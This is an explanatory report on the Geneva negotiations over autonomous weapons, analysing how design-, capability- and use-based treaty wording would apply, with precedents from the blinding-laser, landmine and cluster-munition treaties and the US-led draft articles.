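# Human control and responsibility in the negotiations for an autonomous weapons treaty

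## The Geneva negotiations, the law and three ways to write a ban

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. Governments have had such weapons on their agenda at the United Nations in Geneva since 2013. On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the talks agreed to develop an international instrument on these weapons by 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. They have also yet to agree what it should forbid. Part of the difficulty is how to word a ban. It can depend on what a weapon's makers designed it for, what the weapon is able to do, or how soldiers use it, and the choice can determine whether a particular machine is legal.

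### What makes a weapon autonomous

One example is a small aircraft with a warhead, built to find and destroy radars. A crew launches it towards a stretch of coast where they think the enemy has air defences. It circles there for an hour or two and compares every radar signal it receives with a stored pattern, its target profile. When a signal matches, the aircraft dives at the source and explodes. The crew chose the kind of target, the area and the length of time, but not the particular radar, and they may learn only afterwards which one they hit. This does not require recent artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, which works in roughly this way, dates from around 1990.

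A person operating a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, perhaps from another continent, chooses a particular vehicle and fires at it. The drone may fly itself and even keep its sights on the moving vehicle, but a human selected the target. Most of the drones now in the news are of this kind. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control from a great distance, and cited a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. That figure is little evidence about autonomous weapons, which are less well documented. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that activists point to a few deployments in conflict zones of armed drones that can strike targets independently, but that there has been no widespread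 rollout.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. It sifts intercepted calls and images and gives an analyst a list of buildings or people. One person then approves a strike and another carries it out. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A hundred officers sharing that work would have six minutes for each decision. One may doubt how much they would really decide at that pace, but a rule about autonomous weapons would not settle the matter, because a person still approves each strike.

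The talks officially concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described them as weapons that can select and kill targets without human intervention. The radar hunter, however, attacks equipment, and the people operating that equipment may or may not die. States still dispute whether the word "lethal" should narrow the scope of an instrument.

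### The law that already applies

The UN General Assembly, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). Russia is the most determined opponent of new rules, but its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

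Three duties matter most in an attack. States wrote them into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. They are also customary law, so they bind countries that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The radar hunter's profile must therefore distinguish an air-defence radar from one at a civilian airport.

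Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The aircraft measures only a radar's signal, which is the same on an empty headland as beside a hospital. Someone therefore has to judge proportionality before launch, for every place where the aircraft might strike.

The rule of precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If the aircraft has no radio link, the crew cannot cancel the attack after launch.

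All of these duties fall on people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force: "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law." Hinds also objected that it is wrong to let an algorithm determine who lives and who dies, a concern that better sensors would not resolve.

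Governments disagree about whether the existing duties are enough. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, suggested that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria's delegate replied, in effect, that many different national approaches would undermine the law that everyone claims to accept. Austria's argument is stronger, because if each army decides for itself how much the crew must know about that coast before launch, armies will apply the same duty of proportionality differently.

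### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The Convention is a short framework, and the restrictions are in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon or problem, such as incendiary weapons, landmines or blinding lasers. A state that joins chooses which protocols to accept. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally become another protocol. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny, the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The most recent protocol, from 2003, deals instead with clearing up explosives after the fighting.

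The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that does not want to be bound by new rules could stay out, but consensus also lets it prevent the other parties from adopting them.

Many states still defend the arrangement because it keeps the countries that build these weapons in the talks. India and South Korea made this argument in September 2026. South Africa wanted full negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers could still set a standard, but it would not directly govern the arsenals its drafters worry about most.

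### From 2013 to the report of September 2026

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings were held in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, to continue the work. In 2019 states adopted 11 guiding principles from the group. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

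After that the group's mandate advanced gradually. In 2021 it was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording let delegates draft without first agreeing whether the text would be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years. The parties had hoped for a result before the end of 2025.

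The group needed all three years, during which it met formally for 30 days in total. It worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair put forward in 2024 and kept revising. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report by consensus. The report contains agreed elements on what counts as an autonomous weapon, what the law prohibits, and how people are to exercise control and judgement.

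The group made a round of late cuts to reach consensus. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before adoption, which supports at least part of that complaint. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The American delegate praised the definition and the passages on human control as real advances. These reactions are compatible, because the group agreed on a definition for the first time but did so by dropping much of what most members wanted around it.

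The report was not binding. The group recommended that the parties endorse the elements at their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years, and decide there what to do next.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama arrived with a proposal to open negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within one year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny. The ICRC had asked for the same timetable, with the support of the UN secretary-general and the pope.

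Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, 16 November. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally, according to Politico, as cited in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering and that American delegates, by contrast, were looking for a statement everyone could accept.

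The United States had its own five-year plan for reaching a non-binding agreement. There is some case for a long timetable. In September the American delegate had listed questions on which the experts had run out of time, including how existing law applies in detail to the use of these weapons and when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. The delegate also asked for more meetings each year and for specialist subgroups. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, answered that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The open questions are a reason to take time, but not to decide in advance that the agreement should be non-binding.

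The parties reached the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. They will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and the expert group will report back in 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the conference settled on "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

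Campaigners called the mandate watered down, and it plainly is compared with the seven-country proposal. But it looks somewhat better than the group's earlier mandates. The group was asked to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and it now has to elaborate the instrument itself. The decision leaves open whether that instrument will be binding.

States have at least three forms in mind. Many want a protocol, which would bind the states that accept it. Others want only political commitments. France called for a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Switzerland had said in September that it would consider one, though it still aimed for a binding instrument. Press accounts differ on which states resisted binding rules. Politico's diplomatic sources listed the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, while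 the Guardian also included France and Germany. France is probably better described as favouring a hybrid, since it had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. The Guardian counted China among the states open to a new protocol.

Estimates of how many states favour binding rules vary. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries that have voiced support for a binding instrument, inside the CCW or not. Reuters put the number behind binding rules on a short timetable at around 100, in a report that The News International ran as *Killer robots* (2026). The campaign also gave a stricter count of 66 CCW parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

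Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties, which means 65, can have the UN secretary-general convene a negotiating conference that no single state could veto. The 66 governments that declared themselves ready to negotiate would be enough, with one to spare, but some may not back a conference. They endorsed a draft that later lost some of its contents, and it is easier to declare oneself ready to negotiate than to call a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria all softened their positions in the final hours, for fear of leaving with nothing. Even if a majority called a conference, a protocol would be less certain, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt it in the same manner as the Convention itself.

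### Three ways to write a ban

Thöni described the work ahead as sorting out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate but leave lawful. France's delegate said the September report had confirmed this two-tier approach. The approach is easy to agree with as long as nobody has to say which weapons belong in each tier.

A hypothetical weapon shows how much the wording of a ban matters. A company builds a gun on a tripod to protect airfields against small drones. Radar and a heat camera detect moving objects, software compares them with a target profile, and the gun fires without human approval. The company designed and advertises it only for use against drones. But the target profile is a file, and a technician could replace it with one that matches a walking person and point the gun at a road. Suppose states want to ban autonomous attacks on people.

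They could write a design-intent test and forbid autonomous weapons "designed to attack people". The gun is then lawful, because its makers designed it to attack drones. It may well remain lawful after the technician has changed the file, unless the treaty treats a change of settings as a new design. This wording has the advantage of sparing equipment that somebody might merely misuse, which includes most of an army's equipment. But a weapon's purpose is hard to prove, because the evidence lies in contracts, specifications and test records, all kept by the company and the ministry that bought the gun. They could also write those documents to state a purpose that the treaty allows.

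A capability test would forbid autonomous weapons "able to select and attack people". It would make the gun illegal even on an airfield where it has only ever fired at drones. An inspector with access to the gun could check its capability by experiment, without asking what anyone intended. It is harder to decide how much alteration to allow for. If the inspector must take the gun as delivered, the company will deliver it without the second file. If the inspector may consider anything that new software could add, many air-defence systems also become illegal, and the states that rely on them will not sign. India's delegate warned in September against stigmatising emerging technologies, and the American delegate said that a definition must include neither too much nor too little. Those worries apply most strongly to this kind of wording. The expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025)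 nevertheless uses a capability verb in its working definition, which describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target".

Under a use-based rule, states would forbid armies to use autonomous weapons against people. Anyone could still build, sell and stockpile them, and an army would break the rule only when it set a weapon to fire at people on its own. This approach fits best with distinction, proportionality and precaution, which also govern conduct in an attack. But inspectors would have no violations to find in peacetime. After a killing, an investigator would have to show that the software, not a soldier with a remote trigger, had chosen the target, which may be impossible without the weapon's internal records.

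Drafters can combine the wordings, as the ICRC (2026) did when it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapon systems "designed or used to target humans directly". That clause would not prohibit the airfield gun for its design, but would prohibit its use as soon as an army turned it on the road.

### Where design can enter a treaty

The word "design" can appear in three parts of an instrument, and it does different work in each.

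In the definition, the choice between "designed to" and "can" determines whether the instrument applies at all. Suppose the company had built its gun for an operator to approve every shot and had added an automatic mode for emergencies. If states define an autonomous weapon as one *designed* to engage targets without human intervention, the company can argue that its gun is a supervised weapon with a backup. If that argument succeeds, neither the ban nor any of the regulations will apply to the gun. A definition based on what the gun *can* do would cover it from the start.

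A reference to design has a narrower effect in the ban than in the definition, so a drafting error in the ban does less harm. The gun that its makers meant for drones would not be banned, but it would still be regulated, and the army that owns it would have to meet whatever conditions the instrument sets on human control.

Duties on developers would apply whatever a company's intentions. States could require engineers to fit a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel above a certain angle, to lock the target profile against unauthorised changes, to record each engagement, and to test the gun before an army fields it. Human Rights Watch reported that the September text no longer mentioned design and development, yet the chair still described it as containing measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. How much such measures would require of the people who build the gun,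 rather than those who deploy it, depends on which stages the drafters name.

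## How earlier treaties on lasers, mines and cluster munitions handled design and purpose

Governments have had to choose before whether to base weapons rules on design, capability or use. Between 1980 and 2008 they adopted five texts whose rules depend on what a weapon is for or what it does to people. Three are protocols to the CCW itself, so delegates in Geneva are likely to look to their wording first.

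| Text | Words that decide whether a weapon is covered | What states may not do |
|---|---|---|
| CCW Protocol I (1980) | "primary effect" is to injure by fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Use it |
| CCW Protocol IV (1995) | laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently | Use or transfer it |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) | mines "primarily designed" for a person to set off | Use it without safeguards such as fencing or self-destruction |
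| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | mines "designed" for a person to set off | Use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer it |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | munitions "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions", with exemptions | Use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer it |

### Fragments and lasers

The *Protocol on Non-detectable Fragments* (1980), the CCW's Protocol I, is a single sentence banning the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. The rule covers a weapon's effect and leaves out its design. The word "primary" lets armies keep a mine or grenade with plastic parts, so long as blast or metal does most of the harm. There was little dispute over the rule. A United Nations preparatory report lists sponsors from both sides of the Cold War, including Canada, France, Bulgaria and Cuba, and hardly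 any army had a stake in such a weapon. A surgeon can apply the test by examining the wounded, but it would not help with autonomous weapons, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a program chose the target.

Lasers were more difficult because armies already used them to measure distances and mark targets for guided weapons, and such a beam can blind someone by accident. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes the negotiations from the perspective of an ICRC lawyer who took part in them. In 1994 Sweden proposed banning the use of lasers against people with "the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC wanted a rule that didn't mention intention and proposed a shorter one: "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited."

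Both rules were based on use. When the chair put a similar rule into the draft, British and American delegates feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded an enemy with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the delegates should worry about the potential victims of blinding, not the potential war criminals. The final text left out the general rule. Instead, Article 2 obliges states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding, and Article 3 excludes incidental blinding from the ban.

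The ban on blinding lasers depended mostly on how it described the forbidden weapon. The United States had opposed any protocol until three weeks before the conference, when the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Its delegates brought the phrase to Vienna and explained that it included lasers for which blinding was only one function. The French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". A laser built both to blind soldiers and to wreck sensors would have been illegal on the American reading, legal on the French one and arguable under the British wording. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates spelled out the American meaning in the text. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or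 as one of their combat functions", which leaves little room to argue about which purpose is primary.

It was still necessary to find out what a laser's purposes were. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser that year in a leaflet that said it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy. In the United States, Lockheed Sanders described its rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System as a device for detecting and jamming enemy optics. The American laser could blind people permanently at up to a kilometre, and an army legal review had not excluded using it for that, but only the Chinese laser was plainly a blinding weapon from its maker's description.

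The Pentagon cancelled the American laser weapon programme while the conference was still sitting. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) put the programme's expected value at $250 million. Doswald-Beck saw the cancellation as a sign that states would follow the protocol's general aim and not exploit its wording. That is a fair reading, but the defence secretary made a political choice after pressure from Congress and Human Rights Watch, and another secretary might have relied on the manufacturer's description to keep the programme.

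The wording left one large gap, because the ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, and Article 3 mentions lasers "used against optical equipment" among the legitimate uses. According to Arkin, campaigners told the conference that this amounted to not regulating blinding lasers at all. Doswald-Beck thought the gap was smaller, because a laser does nothing to a pair of binoculars but blinds the person looking through them, so the injury cannot be called incidental. This seems right for binoculars, but the protocol does not spell it out, so a government would have to accept the argument.

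### How "primarily" became a loophole

Mines are a closer precedent because they are crude autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* classes them that way, since a soldier lays the mine and whoever comes along later triggers it.

States adopted *Amended Protocol II* in May 1996 and defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off. They chose this wording because armies often fit anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode the mine if an enemy tries to lift it. Since the person lifting the mine sets it off, it might otherwise count as an anti-personnel mine. Many governments put this explanation on record when they joined. The entry for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, contains nearly identical declarations by Austria,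 Canada, China, France, Germany and Israel, among others.

But "primarily" covers far more than anti-handling devices. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recorded the ICRC's fear that a state could claim another "primary" purpose for what was clearly an anti-personnel mine. Suppose a company sells a mine with a tripwire to stretch across a road and says it is for stopping trucks. People on foot will set it off too. The company can admit this, because under the 1996 wording stopping trucks only has to be the mine's primary purpose, and an outsider can hardly disprove that it is.

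Austria's first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty copied the 1996 definition. Participants at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997 were about evenly divided on whether to keep it. The second draft, in March, dropped "primarily" and instead explicitly exempted anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. This was better drafting, because most governments said they had wanted the word "primarily" only to exempt such mines, and the new wording did so narrowly.

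Other exemptions failed at the final conference in Oslo that September. The United States wanted to keep systems that combine anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The other delegations refused, partly because they did not believe anyone had or was developing such a mine. A company that offers an autonomous weapon able to attack only combatants is in effect asking for Australia's exemption. The treaty does not ban mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, because a person then decides when they explode and whom they hit.

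The anti-handling exemption needed limits because a mine with a device so sensitive that a passer-by can trigger it with a light touch works like an anti-personnel mine, whatever its label. According to Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, Britain proposed that the definition cover devices that go off when someone tries to tamper with "or otherwise disturb" the mine. Norway insisted on "otherwise intentionally disturb", so that a mine that explodes after an innocent act would lose the exemption, and Britain accepted this the next day. On 8 September Australia asked the conference to recognise a consensus that anti-vehicle mines functioning as anti-personnel mines were banned, and no delegation objected. Stephen Goose, who wrote this history, was a delegate of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and had an interest in the outcome, but the absence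 of any objection still counts against the governments that later took the opposite view.

### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

The remaining word, "designed", caused the trouble. Some anti-tank mines have a pressure plate that needs the weight of a vehicle. Others have a tilt rod, an upright stick that fires the mine when pushed over, or a wire that fires it when pulled or broken. A tank will set off any of these mines, but a farmer may also set off those with a rod or wire. In a technical paper for the CCW, Germany reported that a pull of between one and four kilograms could activate a tripwire, and that no tilt rod could be made reasonably safe for individuals.

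The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collected governments' statements on such mines. It listed 22 states that considered them covered by the mine ban treaty, or leaned that way, and six that disagreed or did not want to settle the matter under that treaty. The ICBL (2009) later counted at least two dozen states on the first side and a handful on the other.

Norway argued from the drafting history that delegates had left out "primarily" to cover more mines, so a mine meant mainly for vehicles was still covered if human contact would also explode it. New Zealand conceded that the opposing view had some basis in the treaty's literal wording, but warned that it would let states lay extremely sensitive mines and defend them as designed for vehicles. The ICRC argued that this view led to an absurd result, in which the treaty would protect people from a small explosive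 charge but not from a much larger one.

France answered that its opponents were defining a weapon by its effects instead of its design, which it thought contrary to the law of armed conflict. Britain made a better argument for the same position. It accepted that a mine was banned if "any part of the design purpose" was for a person to detonate it. But it did not accept that "designed to" meant "capable of", because a person might, in rare circumstances, set off almost any mine or other munition.

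This is a good objection to a bare capability test, but not to the ICRC's proposal. In 2003 the ICRC referred to mines that a person "easily" detonates, and its June 2005 statement used the word "likely" (ICRC, 2005). Those words exclude mines that a person would set off only in a freak accident, but still cover mines with tripwires. They also make the dispute one of degree, which governments can settle with a number. Canada, for example, held that no pressure-activated anti-vehicle mine should go off at less than 150 kilograms, a limit that an engineer can test with weights, without asking the manufacturer anything.

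Some national laws went further than the treaty. Zambia's 2003 act covers mines that a light weight or a tripwire "can" detonate, whatever their design. Italy's law is wider still, covering mines that someone could adapt to function like anti-personnel mines. This approach would raise the same difficulty as banning every gun that new software could direct at people.

In practice the two camps were closer than their legal arguments suggest. Britain itself called tilt rods, tripwires and breakwires unacceptable on anti-tank mines. Sweden, which preferred to discuss the matter in the CCW, ordered its soldiers in 2001 to remove the tripwires from certain vehicle mines before taking the mines out of storage. According to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices*, the French defence ministry acknowledged that a person could accidentally set off two of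 its breakwire mines, and was looking for a replacement trigger that could tell people from vehicles.

The legal question stayed open. Japan, Sweden and Britain wanted to deal with sensitive fuses in the CCW. In March 2006, after four years of talks there on anti-vehicle mines, the coordinator reported that the main disagreements remained, according to a UNODA document. Ten years later, the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD 2016) wrote that there had still been no specific international action on such mines. This is a discouraging precedent for delegates who now hope to leave a disputed word for later clarification in the CCW.

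Clear wording does not stop states from leaving a treaty or claiming that they can suspend parts of it, and both have happened with the mine treaty for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "designed". Estonia told campaigners in 2006 that nobody should use mines with tripwires or tilt rods, but it began to withdraw from the treaty in 2025 along with Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, as MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) reported. Ukraine claims that it can suspend some of its obligations during the war, which the campaign's monitors dispute, according to UN News (2025).

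### Cluster munitions and a checklist of features

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, many of which may not explode until a civilian picks them up. The states that began negotiations in Oslo in 2007 promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording described the weapons' effects but did not specify which munitions would be banned.

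The convention they adopted in 2008 defines cluster munitions mainly by their physical features. It covers any conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions" that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The word "designed" causes little trouble here, because a shell that opens and releases bomblets cannot plausibly be for anything else. One exemption covers munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role". The word "exclusively" would let most weapons escape a ban, as the French reading of the laser protocol showed, but it makes an exemption narrower, because a state that wants to keep the weapon must show that it has no other role. The maker of the airfield gun might find that hard to show, because a technician can exchange the gun's target profile.

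Another exemption covers munitions that meet all five of its conditions. The munition must hold fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, be "designed to detect and engage a single target object", and have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic means of deactivating itself. This lets states keep artillery shells such as Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for a vehicle and fire at it. America's Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which releases 40 small warheads, falls under the ban.

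The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons, so the convention already treats a weapon's ability to find a target without a human as one reason to permit it. The drafters wanted to avoid scattering explosives over a wide area. A submunition that aims at one object avoids this, but the object need not be military. Article 36, a British campaign group, complained in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) that nobody had made clear how far the heat of civilian vehicles might trigger SMArt 155 or BONUS. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions but would need access to their sensors and software to determine this.

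### Reading "designed to" in software

One advantage of design wording is that it spares technology with other purposes, as the laser protocol shows. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) pointed out that the protocol did not hold back laser eye surgery, and that armies still use lasers against equipment. Governments are also used to such clauses. The United States and China both accepted one on lasers within weeks of serious negotiation, though blinding lasers are a much narrower class than weapons that select their own targets.

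The disputes over mines show that "designed to" can be read subjectively, as what a weapon's makers wanted it to do, or objectively, as whatever its features make it readily do. The ICRC took the objective view of mines. It held that "design" meant neither "intent" nor "label", and that if a person could easily set off a mine, that was a result of its design. France was closer to the subjective view. States that want the objective reading in a new instrument should write it into the text, as the laser negotiators did with "one of their combat functions". The mine negotiators left readers to infer it, and their governments were still arguing about it more than a decade later.

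The two readings usually give the same answer for a tripwire, because anyone can see the wire and work out who will walk into it. They give different answers when the trigger is a sensor. Landmine Monitor was confident that the ban covered tripwires and tilt rods, but it found too little data to judge whether a person could set off mines fitted with acoustic, infrared, seismic and some other sensors, all of them simple compared with image-recognition software.

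Software is also easier to change. Slovenia had 8,228 TMRP-6 anti-tank mines, which normally needed heavy pressure to detonate but could be fitted with a tilt rod when soldiers expected tanks. Its defence ministry argued in 2003 that the rod was for exceptional cases. Such a mine is much like a gun with an optional second target profile, except that an inspector can find the rods in a depot and have them destroyed, while someone can copy or delete a file in seconds. The Mine Ban Treaty offers a partial solution, since the delegates in Oslo accepted that it also covered explosive devices improvised or adapted to serve as anti-personnel mines. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would treat the technician who loads the second profile as a designer, although somebody would still have to discover the change.

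Even complete access to the code might not reveal a weapon's purpose. Suppose inspectors find that the airfield gun's software can recognise a human figure. The company may have included this so that the gun could attack people, or so that it would hold fire when somebody walked onto the runway. The recognition software could be identical in both cases, and the difference might be a single setting that controls what the gun does after it recognises a person. The inspectors could test whether the gun fires at a dummy, but that would show only how it behaves with that day's settings.

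## The United States-led draft articles: banning systems designed for unlawful use

In March 2023 the United States and five allies proposed a test for autonomous weapons based on what they are designed to do. Their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) would forbid states to design such weapons to attack civilians, a much narrower purpose than that of blinding weapons or anti-personnel mines. A weapon designed to find and kill soldiers on its own would stay lawful, provided the army developed and used it with the care described in the other articles.

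The United States sponsored the seven draft articles of 13 March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the same six countries had offered a set of non-binding principles and good practices a year earlier. UNODA lists a second revision of the articles from 2023, with Poland as a seventh sponsor, but the prohibitions barely changed. The March text refers to civilian harm "excessive in relation to" the military advantage, while the second revision, as quoted in a 2024 US submission to the UN secretary-general, uses "excessive in proportion to".

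The sponsors' definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" while its operator does nothing more, whatever its makers intended. It is less clear whether "with lethal force" covers a gun that shoots down missiles, since it may not kill anyone. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* raises the concern that "operator", without the word "human", might one day include a machine. The risk looks small because Article 3 requires operators to have an intention and Article 6 refers to a chain of human command, but adding "human" before "operator" would remove it.

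### The prohibitions

| Provision | Rule | What decides whether a weapon complies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, opening | No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause superfluous injury or are otherwise incapable of lawful use | Its nature and effects |
| Article 1(1)(a) | No weapon "designed to" target civilians or civilian objects, or to spread terror among civilians | The purpose of the design |
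| Article 1(1)(b) | No weapon "designed to" conduct engagements that would invariably do excessive harm to civilians | The design, judged by its effects |
| Article 1(1)(c) | No weapon "designed to" conduct engagements for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible | The design, judged by who answers for the attack |
| Article 1(2) | Development only of weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control | What the weapon allows its users to do |
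| Articles 2 to 5 | Distinction, proportionality and precaution in each attack | How soldiers use it |

The opening of Article 1 restates existing law, and the sponsors explain that they want to prevent weapons that "cannot, under any circumstances" comply with it. Few weapons fit that description, since an army could lawfully use even a gun that fires at everything that moves if it set the gun up on a stretch of front that all civilians had left. Most of the draft's practical limits therefore come from the more specific rules.

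The ban on designing a weapon to target civilians depends only on the purpose of the design, so it does not cover designs that merely ignore the difference between civilians and soldiers. For example, a company whose target profile matches every adult-sized source of heat has plainly designed a weapon to target people, but it can deny having designed one to target civilians.

Article 1(1)(b) can cover a weapon designed to fight in a way that harms civilians, even if its makers did not want that harm. But because the harm must "invariably" be excessive, the rule forbids almost nothing. Whether harm is excessive depends on what the attack achieves, so a strike that kills thirty bystanders may be lawful against one target and unlawful against another. A weapon that did excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not break the rule, though a drone programmed to wait until a single enemy private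 was standing in a crowd probably would.

Article 1(1)(c) is odd because a commander's responsibility comes from the law, and a weapon's design cannot remove it. The United States holds that the use of an autonomous weapon never excludes legal responsibility. If so, the article would ban no weapons. It makes more sense as a ban on weapons that can start an attack nobody ordered, such as a patrol boat that finishes its mission and selects another.

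Under Article 1(2), states may develop only autonomous weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. To achieve this, states should test the weapons rigorously, review their legality and consider limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They should also consider ways to reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Because the rule does not use the words "designed to", an inspector could apply it without asking what anyone intended, which makes it the most useful part of the article.

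Even a clear breach of Article 1 would have limited consequences. The article forbids states to design or use systems intended for unlawful use, but unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, it would not require a state to destroy any it already had.

### The rules on use and accountability

Article 2 allows soldiers to rely on software to identify, select or engage targets, but only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they may rely on it can depend on how well it is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. This is sensible because a ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can reasonably trust the software's choices without checking them, while a crew with an hour ought to check.

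Under Article 3, commanders and operators must intend to strike military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough in the circumstances to direct force at them. Alternatively, they may intend to operate the weapon inside a place that is itself a military objective, such as a mountain pass, to keep the enemy out. A commander who relies on this alternative does not have to name any kind of target.

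Article 4 forbids a commander to order an attack when the commander "has assessed" that the civilian harm will be excessive. Additional Protocol I refers to harm that "may be expected", which is stricter because a commander who never made an assessment can still break the rule. The duty of due diligence in Article 2 probably closes the gap, though copying the Protocol would have been simpler. Article 4 also lists useful factors to consider, including how many civilians are in the area while the weapon operates and how well the weapon performs.

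The precautions in Article 5 include changing the time or place of an attack, warning civilians and monitoring the weapon. Commanders may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon when that would itself be a feasible precaution, which implies that an army could sometimes be at fault for not using one.

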